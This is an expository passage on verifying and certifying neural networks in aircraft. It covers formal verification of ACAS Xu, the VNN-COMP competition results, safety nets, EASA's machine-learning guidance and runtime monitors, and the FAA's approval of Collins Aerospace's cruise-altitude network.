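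- If vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network either repeats it or advises "clear of conflict". After 11 hours, Reluplex found a counterexample in the one network tested. The network disagreed with the table there, as simulations had already suggested, and the team planned to retrain it.

A fourth property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers then judged the failures acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. That seems reasonable, but it means they revised the specification after seeing the result, and an assessor would want a written record of why.

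Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that it is as hard as a large family of puzzles for which nobody knows a fast general method. Their argument turns one of these puzzles into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clause:

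clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

The result is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all the clauses, and the total can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. So a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every such puzzle quickly. This applies to the worst case, and networks trained in practice may be much easier to verify. Anyone can still check a counterexample by running the network once.

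### How a verifier bounds the dose

The repaired dosing network from the first section computes ReLU(x − 6) − ReLU(x − 14) for readings from 4 to 20, and the dose must not exceed 10. Checking three cases by hand proved this, but a network with 300 ReLUs could require 2³⁰⁰ cases. Newer verifiers therefore start with a rough estimate and divide the problem only where the estimate is too loose.

The simplest estimate calculates the range of each ReLU separately. If x lies between 4 and 20, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 14 and the second between 0 and 6. These ranges allow a difference as large as 14 − 0 = 14, which is above the limit, so the estimate cannot prove that the difference stays within it. The estimate is too pessimistic because it combines the first ReLU's value at x = 20 with the second's value at x = 4.

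The verifier can split the range at 14. For readings from 4 to 14, the first ReLU is at most 8 and the second is zero, so the dose is at most 8 and this half is proved. For readings from 14 to 20, the first ReLU is between 8 and 14 and the second is between 0 and 6, so the estimate is 14 again. More splitting would eventually work, because the estimate for any piece of the upper half is 8 plus the width of the piece. Three pieces of width 2 would each give exactly 10. But cutting every input into three makes 243 pieces for a network with five inputs, and far too many for one that reads an image.

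Keeping the formulas is better than reducing them to ranges. When x is above 14, both ReLUs pass their inputs through, so the dose is (x − 6) − (x − 14). The x cancels, which leaves exactly 8.

When a ReLU could be either on or off, the verifier can still enclose it between straight lines. This is called linear relaxation. Over the whole range from 4 to 20, two facts hold:

- ReLU(x − 6) is at most ⅞(x − 4), the line that joins its values at the two ends of the range.
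- ReLU(x − 14) is at least a(x − 14), for any slope a between 0 and 1.

The dose is therefore at most ⅞(x − 4) − a(x − 14). With a = 0 this can reach 14, which is no better than before. With a = ⅞ the x cancels and the bound is 8.75, so the verifier proves the limit of 10 without splitting anything. The bound depends heavily on the slope a, which the best tools adjust automatically.

If the limit were 8.5, a bound of 8.75 would be too loose. The verifier would split on the second ReLU, as above, and find a maximum of 8 on both sides. This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound, discards every part of the problem that the bound proves, splits the remaining parts on an undecided ReLU or on an input, and repeats. It stops when nothing is left or when it finds a counterexample. If it runs out of time first, the engineers don't learn whether the property holds.

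### What verifiers can handle now

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or producing a counterexample. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, used linear relaxation and branch and bound to solve 2,575 problems in the main track.

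It won again in 2026 against twelve other tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Its results on five sets of problems show how uneven the difficulty is:

| Networks | Parameters in each network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
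|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The original ACAS Xu properties are no longer difficult to check. Three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, including the one property on which Reluplex had not reached an answer. At least 36 of the 47 counterexamples concern failures that Katz and colleagues had already reported.

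A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The properties of the 138-million-parameter classifier concern small changes to particular photographs, in some cases to a single pixel. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but they use operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. No tool proved any property of the traffic sign classifiers. The organisers also included 60 problems on image classifiers whose developers had trained them to be easier to verify, and α,β-CROWN solved 38.

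Verifiers are software and can give wrong answers. In 2025 the organisers counted 62 incorrect results in the main track. SobolBox, which searches for extreme outputs by sampling and can miss them, produced 55 of these results. The 2026 total was 1,135, but this includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, an unfinished tool, accounted for 955, and its developer reported a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

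Some of the reported proofs may contain errors that nobody has noticed. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. Under the rules, a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and none did. ACT may be better at these problems, but it had ten incorrect results elsewhere. The problem set's designers had also removed most of the cases with counterexamples and warned that the set might not expose unsound tools.

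This matters for certification because DO-333 accepts only sound analyses. One remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a small, independent program can check it, as proof assistants do for ordinary code. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition. Checkable proofs would also make it less important who or what wrote the verifier. Two researchers had an AI coding tool, Claude Code, write the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. It solved 3,108 problems with no incorrect results, which is impressive, but for now a regulator would have to treat those results as test evidence.

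### Safety nets

Christensen and colleagues train a network on the table, run it at every point of the grid instead of using a verifier, and store the correct advice for each point the network gets wrong. These corrections form a safety net, which the system checks first. It uses the network only if the situation is not listed there.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
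| Grid points for each network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

By these figures, the list has about 7,500 corrections for HCAS and 810,000 for VCAS. Each system fits in the 512 MB of a current flight management computer, whereas the full table would need at least 4 GiB. On a workstation, each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond, and ACAS X needs about one answer per second.

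Testing is as good as proof here because the grid is finite and the researchers tried every point on it, just as 17 tests were enough for a dosing device whose sensor reported only whole numbers. They also don't need to worry, as they usually would, about the network memorising its training data, because memorising the table is the aim. With its list of errors, a poor network would be just as correct as a good one, but its list would be longer. The list is also a useful record, because an assessor could rerun the network over the grid and confirm that no error is missing.

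The guarantee holds only at the grid points, and real aircraft are usually between them. The system rounds each situation to the nearest point, whereas the original tables blend the scores of neighbouring points. The rounding can be coarse, because HCAS has 41 bearings for the full circle, or about one every nine degrees. An earlier safety net, from 2021, gave a stronger guarantee. Its developers divided the space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers, including Reluplex, to try to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout each box. If they could not prove this for a box, they added it to the list. They did this only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to conflict.

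HCAS also simplifies the problem by assuming both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. They expect a full-scale safety net to be considerably larger, and nobody has yet shown that one would fit.

### Properties that say too little

The 2017 property about an intruder straight ahead only requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict". A network that always advised "strong left" would satisfy it, even if a left turn led into the intruder's path. The property also covers only distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, although the networks accept distances up to about 60,000 feet. Networks that pass one set of properties can easily fail another. The 2026 competition included 50 new problems on whether ACAS Xu networks respond monotonically, meaning that an output moves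 in only one direction as an input rises. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50. It is less clear whether these failures would endanger anyone.

Checking a broader property can reveal more important behaviour. In 2023, Cong Liu and Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace and Denis Osipychev of Boeing studied a collision avoidance network that had learned by trial and error in simulation rather than by copying a table. They used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to check whether the network could take an aircraft from a safe distance to an unsafe one in encounters such as head-on approaches and overtaking. They found situations in which the network could do so.

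A safety net addresses the objection about coverage by using the whole table as the specification, so every point on the grid is included. The table could still be wrong. It came from a model of how aircraft move and a judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one collision. Simulations and flight tests have to support both, as they would if the system used no network.

### Rounding errors

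Rounding errors can also undermine proofs about these networks. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it exceeded one millionth, but acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness. In 2025, the competition's organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Since 2026, a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of one ten-thousandth still earns points but cannot overturn another tool's proof.

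For many properties, a large enough margin makes rounding errors harmless. If the dose never exceeds 8 and the limit is 10, an error in the fourth decimal place can't matter. For ACAS Xu, engineers could require the right advice to beat the alternatives by more than any plausible rounding error. Some tools also account for rounding directly, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. Szász and colleagues built their misleading networks on purpose, and normal training is unlikely to produce one. The tests on the target computer that DO-333 already requires would help catch any remaining errors.

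### The aircraft and the pilot

A proof about the network covers one piece of advice at a time. Advice that is right at each moment can still lead to a collision if the aircraft turns more slowly than the designers assumed, or if the intruder turns the same way. Katz and colleagues left for future work the question of whether following the advice avoids collisions.

Other researchers have since analyzed the network together with the aircraft's motion. They start with a set of possible positions for the two aircraft, work out all the advice the network could give across that set, move the aircraft forward a step, and repeat. According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers used this approach in 2019 to prove that HCAS and VCAS avoid collisions in a model of the encounter. The 2026 competition also had 12 problems that combine a controller with a model of the machine it controls. The best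 tools solved all of them, with six proofs and six counterexamples, but the machine models had only two to six state variables.

Such a proof holds only if pilots behave as its model assumes. In the German team's design, the pilot first judges whether the advice is safe to follow, which takes time, and may then refuse it. A proof can allow for any delay up to, say, five seconds, but, as with MCAS, it cannot show that pilots will respond in time.

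### Does this image show a runway?

The hardest limit to overcome is specifying what a network that processes camera images should do. To prove that a network recognises runways, engineers would need to define, in terms of pixel values, every image that shows one. There is no accepted definition, and engineers who could write one would have little need for the network. Networks that take instrument readings as input, such as one that estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts, are much easier to specify.

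Engineers usually prove something weaker. They take a photograph that a person has labelled and prove that the network's answer stays the same under every small change to the pixels. In the transformer problems, each pixel value could change by 1/255, which is one step of brightness. Such a proof rules out some strange failures, but it doesn't show that the network will recognise a different photograph, or the same runway in fog. Training a network for verification also makes it less accurate. For changes of up to 8/255, a classifier trained this way got only 57% of ordinary test images right, and the proofs covered about 35% of the images. In another set of problems, the camera can move by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

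A more ambitious approach replaces the camera with a second network that generates images. Ladner and colleagues include an example in which a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The second network takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers representing other variations in the scene. Engineers can then state the property in terms of position and heading. Several tools solved all 60 problems, proving the property in 59 and finding a counterexample in one. The proofs cover every image the second network can generate from inputs within the stated ranges. Test runs at an airport would be needed to check whether those images resemble what a real camera records, for example on a wet taxiway at dusk.

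## Europe's aviation rules: separate duties to assure, explain and record

The Swiss company Daedalean has worked with EASA on a camera system that guides pilots to a runway, although nobody can define exactly which images show one. EASA's March 2024 guidance, Issue 2 of its Concept Paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, includes the system as an example. Under this guidance, a company needs evidence that the network learned its task properly, explanations for engineers and for pilots, and a record of what the system does in service, but it doesn't need a complete specification or a proof.

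| Duty | Who uses the result | Purpose | Example of an objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning assurance | Developer and regulator | Show that the developer found and corrected errors in the learning process | Give numerical bounds on performance with new data (LM-04) |
| Development explainability | Engineers, regulators and accident investigators | Understand how the network produces its results, and look for bias and unintended behaviour | Identify and document methods of explanation that meet these needs (EXP-03) |
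| Operational explainability | Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance staff | Help the user judge a particular output | Present explanations in a clear and unambiguous form (EXP-11) |
| Data recording | Airlines, the designer and accident investigators | Monitor safety in service and reconstruct accidents | Provide the means to record and retrieve the data that explain the system's behaviour (EXP-09) |

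EASA's "AI assurance" building block contains learning assurance, development explainability and recording as separate duties. Operational explainability belongs to a second block, on human factors. A third contains the safety, security and ethics assessments, which every company has to carry out in full. The fourth, safety risk mitigation, deals with the uncertainty that remains after the other work.

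EASA wrote the guidance, which is not law, to show companies early what it is likely to expect. It can apply the guidance to a particular aircraft project through that project's certification documents. The guidance covers two levels of AI. At Level 1, the system helps a person who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions itself, while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. The network must stay fixed once it enters service, because EASA does not yet accept systems that keep learning during use.

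### Learning assurance

Engineers of conventional flight software can trace each line of code back to a requirement. In a neural network, training data take over much of the role of detailed requirements, so EASA wants the data managed with the same discipline. It defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that show, "at an adequate level of confidence", that the developer has found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. The trained system must meet its requirements, including when it encounters new data or disturbances.

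The work starts with the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the AI component is meant to operate. For a runway camera, these might include the distance to the runway, the height of the sun and the weather. Engineers collect data from across the domain and divide them into three sets: one to train the network, one to tune it and one for the final test. For safety-related systems, the test set must not share any data points with the other two.

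EASA suggests checking for gaps in the data by dividing the range of each condition into intervals and counting the examples in every combination. Five conditions with ten intervals each give 100,000 combinations. When engineers later confirm that they have measured performance thoroughly enough, EASA asks them to cover all pairs of conditions. Five conditions form ten pairs with 100 combinations each, or 1,000 in total, and a single test covers ten of them. This requires far fewer tests, but they could miss a fault that appears only with a low sun, a wet runway and snow along the edges, just as four tests with full coverage missed the faulty landing-gear warning.

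EASA commissioned MLEAP, a two-year research project that ended in May 2024, to find practical methods for the hardest of these objectives. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tested methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control instructions, spotting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions (ACAS Xu). They identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the methods they tested could isolate even some of these factors, and they concluded that no single method was enough. The methods helped organise an assessment, but experts still had to interpret the results. A company's claim that its data cover the operational design domain will therefore rest partly on expert judgement, even if its documentation is thorough.

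### Bounds on performance with new data

Under objective LM-04, a company should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". Generalisation is a network's ability to handle data it has not seen before, and the generalisation gap is the difference between its error rate during development and its error rate in service. A bound is a statement that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is smaller than some figure. Issue 2 includes a classic formula for that figure:

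gap < √[ (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ]

Here n is the number of training examples, and d measures how flexible the chosen type of network is. It is the largest number of examples that networks of this type could label in every possible way. A very flexible network can fit almost any training set, so a low error rate on that set is weak evidence that it will do well on new data.

Suppose d is 13,000, the number of parameters in one ACAS Xu network, although d can be considerably larger for networks with several layers. With a million training examples and δ at 5%, the formula gives a gap of up to 26 percentage points. A network with no errors in training could then be wrong about a quarter of the time in service. The company would need about 1.6 billion examples to reduce the bound to one percentage point. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models are often too loose to use "without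 an unreasonable amount of training data".

It suggests relying on the test set in the meantime, because bounds from testing do not depend on the size of the network. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, shows that about 15,000 independent test examples are enough for 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one. As with the hospital's log, this holds only if the examples are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as the flights, and 15,000 video frames from a dozen landings are not independent.

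The calculation also assumes that the developer used the test set only once. If engineers test 100 versions of the network and keep the best, its score is partly luck, and they would need about 38,000 examples for the same guarantee. EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a test may invalidate the test set, in which case the company needs a new one. A regulator can learn how many versions were tested only from the development records, so those records are a necessary part of the statistical evidence.

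Even a tight bound is much weaker than a proof, because it limits only the average error rate, and all the errors could still occur at the same airport. One percentage point is also very large by aviation standards. By the rule of three, showing an error rate below one in a million would take about 3 million independent tests without an error. Galibert and colleagues also found that developers misunderstand these bounds, and that some measures based on the size of a network's parameters give better values to networks that generalise worse.

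### Stability and robustness

Three further objectives concern disturbances:

- LM-11 covers the learning process. If engineers replace some training examples or start from different random numbers, they should get a network that behaves similarly.
- LM-12 covers the trained network under ordinary variation, such as sensor noise, across the whole operational design domain.
- LM-13 covers adverse conditions, including fog, inputs from outside the domain, and inputs that somebody has designed to cause errors.

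Stability is a useful property because engineers can specify it without knowing the correct output. In the faulty dosing network from the first section, the dose jumps from 8 to 13 as the reading goes from 19.9 to 20. Engineers could find this fault by using a verifier to check whether a change of 0.1 in the reading can ever move the dose by more than 1, even if they hadn't specified the limit of 10.

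For LM-13, EASA calls formal methods promising but "limited to local evaluations", meaning proofs about inputs close to a chosen one. Such proofs cover little of a large domain. If each proof covers a strip 0.2 wide, 80 of them cover every reading from 4 to 20 on the dosing device. With five such inputs, covering every combination takes 80⁵ proofs, or about 3.3 billion. EASA's description was too pessimistic for small networks even in 2024, since Katz and colleagues had already proved properties of ACAS Xu over very wide ranges of distance and speed. It was fair for networks that process images, and mostly still is.

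Galibert and colleagues distinguish disturbances to pixels, objects, scenes and whole scenarios. The usual proofs about images cover only pixel disturbances, so engineers still rely mainly on test cases for disturbances such as snow on a runway.

EASA comes closest to requiring proof in objective IMP-06, which applies when engineers convert a network to run on an aircraft, for example by storing its numbers with fewer digits. They should verify that the conversion has not harmed the properties they established earlier, and EASA expects "specific verification methods (e.g. formal methods)" to be necessary. Proof makes sense here because the original network serves as the specification. Nobody has to formally define a runway, and engineers only need to show that the two networks never differ by more than a stated tolerance. But EASA leaves some room for a weaker check, because it also mentions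 running the same test set on both versions and comparing the results.

### A trial with aircraft bearings

EASA had examined formal methods more closely in a project with Collins Aerospace, which ended in April 2023 with a report called *ForMuLA*. They studied a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so a mistake would not directly affect control of the aircraft. According to EASA's summary, the trial showed that formal methods, together with statistical ones, could help check the quality of the data, the network's stability and robustness, and whether it behaves as intended. The stability check corresponds closely to objective LM-12, the robustness check to LM-13, and the last check to LM-10, which covers checking the trained network against its requirements.

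An estimate of bearing life is a good subject for proof because engineers know something about how it should behave. Two typical properties, with invented numbers, are:

- **Stability:** if every sensor reading changes by up to 1%, the estimate changes by at most 20 hours.
- **Monotonicity:** if a sign of wear increases and everything else stays the same, the estimate does not rise.

To check monotonicity, a verifier takes two copies of the network, gives one an input showing more wear, and searches for a case where that copy predicts a longer life. Collins Aerospace had entered networks of this kind as problems in the 2022 VNN-COMP, the verification competition. The stability and monotonicity properties were stated around individual test points, so proofs of them were local in EASA's sense.

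Neither property shows that the estimate is accurate. A network that outputs "500 hours" for every bearing is stable and never raises its estimate as wear increases. To check accuracy, engineers would have to compare the network's estimates with how long real bearings lasted before wearing out. The proofs would add to this comparison by covering combinations of readings that are missing from the bearing data.

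The project did not recommend particular tools. According to EASA's summary, the main difficulty was scalability, and tools needed further development before companies could use them on larger networks with many inputs. The tools have since improved, though unevenly. ForMuLA shows that a regulator was willing to consider proof as part of the evidence for a learned component, but not how much testing a company could then leave out.

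### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results. An engineer investigating an error may want to see which parts of an image influenced the network. A pilot on approach does not need that much detail, so EASA sets separate objectives for each.

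A company should work out what engineers, regulators and accident investigators each need to understand, then choose suitable methods of explanation. Some methods explain the network as a whole, for example by generating the image that most strongly activates one of its units. Others, such as saliency maps, explain a single output by highlighting the pixels that mattered most to it. EASA presents these methods as examples and expects research to change them. It hopes explanations will help reveal bias and unintended behaviour, but it doesn't treat them as a substitute for learning assurance. Learning assurance comes first because, without confidence in the system's performance, "AI explainability is impractical".

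That order makes sense because a clear explanation of how an unreliable runway detector reached one answer gives a pilot little reason to trust its next one.

Explanations have to be useful to pilots, controllers and maintenance staff while they work. Under objective EXP-12, an explanation should let the user assess whether a decision is appropriate. The dosing explanation "high reading, high dose" would fail this test. A better one might be that the dose is higher than any given to a similar patient.

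The timing of an explanation also depends on the situation. If a system is about to lower the landing gear, EASA wants the crew to know beforehand, because the gear changes how the aircraft flies. When seconds count, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation, and the system can give one later. This is sensible for the crew's workload, but it means explanations are least available as a safety check when the crew most urgently needs to catch a wrong action. EASA partly makes up for this through training, which should teach pilots how the system works before they fly with it.

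Objective EXP-17 may be the hardest to meet. Under it, the company should ensure that each explanation is valid, but EASA suggests no method for doing so. A pilot in the cockpit cannot check whether an explanation matches the computation behind it. For now, each company has to propose its own evidence and persuade the regulator to accept it.

How much a system must explain to its user depends mainly on how it shares work with people, and some systems need no new explanations. A Level 1A system, such as one that highlights nearby traffic on a display, barely changes the pilot's work, so EASA considers the existing rules for cockpit design sufficient. If that system is critical to safety, learning assurance still applies in full, because the assurance required depends mainly on what happens if the system fails.

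### What the recordings are for

EASA lists three uses for recorded data. Airlines use it to monitor how safely their crews operate with the system. The designer uses it to check whether the system performs as expected in daily service. Official investigators use it after an accident or serious incident to prevent another, rather than to assign blame. One recorder can serve all three uses, and it doesn't have to be part of the AI system.

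The recording requirements depend on how the data will be used. For routine monitoring, the data should be enough to detect a departure from expected behaviour, establish when it happened and how severe it was, and follow trends over time. For investigations, the data should let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and see where communication between the crew and the system broke down. That may mean recording voices or images of what the crew did. On an aircraft, data for investigations should be stored in a memory unit that survives a crash and keeps its contents without power. Recording should start automatically, no later than when the system starts operating, and continue for as long as the system operates.

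An accurate record of the network's inputs is particularly valuable because the network stays fixed in service. Investigators can reproduce an error by feeding the same inputs into the same version, then change one input at a time to find the cause. This would be much harder if the network had kept learning after the accident, unless somebody had saved every version.

Nobody looked at the previous flight's data before the Lion Air crash, which shows why routine monitoring needs its own objective. EASA wants the designer to decide in advance which data to collect, and to set thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that the original assumptions still hold. For example, a designer might discover that snow is much more common in a runway camera's images than in its training data. The system should also check whether its inputs are within the operational design domain and assess the confidence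 level of its outputs, and the results go into the recording.

All of these uses begin once the system is flying. The objectives do not appear to let a company make up for weaker learning assurance with better recording, and EASA has a different remedy when assurance falls short. Records from service can still affect later decisions, because "relevant in-service experience" is one of the factors a company considers when deciding how much extra protection a system needs.

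EASA also expects organisations to ensure that outsiders, especially the approving authorities, can audit their safety-related AI systems. This gives regulators access to the evidence but does not guarantee its quality.

### Monitors and backup systems

Safety risk mitigation is for cases where engineers may not be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective on learning assurance and explainability. Under objective SRM-01, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds a layer of protection under SRM-02. EASA's main example is a runtime monitor, a separate and usually simpler component that checks the network's outputs during use. When an output looks wrong, the monitor disables the AI system and a conventional backup takes over. In some cases, letting the pilot switch off the AI function may be enough.

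For the dosing device, a monitor could be a single rule:

dose given = the smaller of f(x) and 10

Anyone can prove that this dose never exceeds 10, whatever the network computes. At a reading of 20, the faulty network would give 10 instead of 13. Engineers would not have to analyse the network, which makes formal verification practical for systems built around very large networks if the dangerous outputs are easy to recognise.

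These protections are often inadequate. The dosing rule would accept a dose of 8 for a patient who needs 1. A monitor for a runway camera could compare the camera's estimate of the aircraft's position with satellite navigation, but someone must decide how large a difference is suspicious. The monitor will keep rejecting good estimates if the threshold is too tight and miss bad ones if it is too loose. A monitor that shares a faulty sensor with the network may not help either. EASA therefore wants companies to include these protections in the safety assessment and, where necessary, make them independent of the AI component.

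The extra layer can compensate only for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, not for an incomplete safety or security assessment. This is presumably because engineers need the safety assessment to know which failures the monitor should catch.

### No networks at levels A or B

Even with these protections, EASA decided to "initially accept only applications" whose AI components contain no items at assurance levels A or B, or at the corresponding top levels for air traffic control software. Level C is therefore the highest level open to a network on an aircraft, provided it uses supervised learning, in which the network trains on examples with known answers. For unsupervised learning, which has no such answers, EASA would accept only level D, partly because generalisation bounds are even harder to obtain.

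EASA's two reasons are that there is little operating experience with the guidance and that some of the difficult objectives for the most critical systems still lack an accepted means of compliance. The clearest case is LM-04, for which the theoretical bounds are too loose. Issue 2 describes some methods for data completeness, robustness, and checking the generalisation bounds, and leaves the details to MLEAP, whose report appeared two months later. Graphics processors, the chips that commonly run neural networks, also need their own guidance, because existing hardware rules do not deal with the complicated ways their parts can interfere with each other.

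In conventional aircraft design, engineers can sometimes develop a component to a lower assurance level because an independent one protects against its failure. EASA ruled out such reductions for items within AI components, so engineers cannot avoid the limit by adding a monitor. For example, a collision avoidance network that needs level A still needs it when a backup is added.

The limit depends on a correct hazard assessment. A failure rated "major" normally leads to level C, which EASA would accept. Boeing gave that rating to an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight. Learning assurance would not correct a mistaken assumption about how quickly pilots react.

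EASA intends to revisit the limit once it has more experience. Experience at level C will reveal practical problems but can do little to demonstrate the failure rates expected at higher levels. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 3 million hours annually. Even if the network never failed, the fleet would need ten years to show a rate below one failure in 10 million hours, the usual figure for hazardous failures, which correspond to level B. It would need 1,000 years to show the rate for catastrophic failures, which correspond to level A. Both figures assume that nobody updates the network. Unless EASA accepts much less certainty than the rates imply, it will need stronger evidence from development, and proof is one of the few possible sources.

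### From guidance to rules

EASA is now turning the guidance into regulation. Its plan, set out in *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, is based on Issue 2 and has two main stages. The first creates a general framework for trustworthy AI, with accepted methods for complying with it. The second adapts the existing rules for each part of aviation, from aircraft design and maintenance to drones and air traffic controller licensing.

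EASA published its first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the public had three months to comment. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements also treat logging, transparency and robustness as separate duties, so the Concept Paper's structure fits them well. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists technical robustness, explainability, risk mitigation and human oversight among the proposed framework's elements. Companies would classify a system by how much authority it has and adjust the assurance work to the system's effect on safety.

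The first proposal doesn't settle the details for each field. EASA told Halldale that a second proposal would link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned it for 2026. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal among its recent work but not the second. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported the same month that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular domains. Until those requirements exist, companies and EASA can continue to use the Concept Paper project by project. An industry group is also drafting a more detailed standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

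The conference paper keeps assurance and explainability as separate themes, although EASA warns against treating them as separate checklists. The paper also includes a principle for AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output without such a check. This principle would suit AI models that write proofs about flight software, since a qualified proof checker can verify every proof. A model that summarises test results for an engineer would be harder to approve, because checking the summary properly means reading the results.

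In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic; and Level 3, where the person responsible may be far away or absent. Operational explainability loses its purpose without a pilot or controller to read an explanation and step in, so approval would have to depend more on learning assurance and on monitors that work without human help.

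## The FAA: a neural network that advises on cruising altitude

The FAA started with individual products, whereas EASA wrote general guidance first and then began applying it to products. An early product at the FAA was the Recommended Cruise Level function from Collins Aerospace, which suggests an aircraft's best cruising altitude.

Jets usually burn less fuel in the thin air at high altitude, but a heavily loaded jet can't climb as high, and the wind may be better lower down. The best altitude changes during a flight as the aircraft burns fuel and the weather shifts. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report that Collins used a compact neural network to advise on altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed a lot of computing. As with the ACAS Xu table, engineers could already work out the right answers, and the network approximated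 them with less computing.

The function gave pilots no new capability. Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel that "the goal was to test the certification path itself" (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Collins and the FAA worked together on the project for more than a year. They chose a function at assurance level D, where a failure has only a minor effect, so that they could study the new kinds of evidence with little risk to flights. A poor recommendation would probably waste some fuel. The pilot decides whether to follow the network's advice, and the crew would normally need permission from air traffic control before acting on it.

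### What the FAA accepted

The FAA settles unusual certification questions in a document called an issue paper. To start the process, Collins submitted a description of the network in three parts:

- its design and intended use, including the operational design domain;
- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the tools and settings it used in training;
- test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

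The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording the method. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The approval settles which evidence the FAA will accept for this network, but that evidence must still be supplied for any product that contains the network.

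The first two parts are documentation and the third is testing. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no formal analysis. They give only a summary, so Collins may have done some. But Bezzecchi's co-author Darren Cofer works at Collins and has used the verifier Marabou on another network, so he would probably have mentioned a proof if it had been part of the case.

Testing suits this function well because the old algorithm can supply the right answer for any situation. Suppose Collins required that following the network's advice burn at most 1% more fuel than following the algorithm's. If engineers tested 3 million situations drawn at random from those aircraft meet in service, and the network never exceeded the limit, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that it exceeds the limit in fewer than one in a million situations. At one second per comparison, a single computer would finish in about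 35 days.

The same requirement would be difficult to prove, because a verifier would need the old algorithm in a form it could analyse. Engineers could more easily prove simpler properties, such as that the recommended altitude does not rise when the aircraft is heavier and the weather is the same. A one-line cap like the dosing device's would be enough to keep the advice below the aircraft's maximum altitude.

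### Why a critical function would be harder

Collins also avoided the hardest part of the problem because its software was level D. At that level, DO-178C requires tests against the high-level requirements, but not structural coverage or a check of the code against low-level requirements. Those two checks are required from level C up, and a neural network cannot satisfy either in a useful way. Because Collins did not have to do them, the cruise-level approval gives little guidance on what should replace them.

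Most proposed uses of neural networks in aircraft also lack an algorithm that supplies the right answers. To test a network that detects runways or obstacles in camera images, people must label the images, or engineers must generate them in a simulator and show that they resemble real ones. Producing three million checked examples this way would be a major project.

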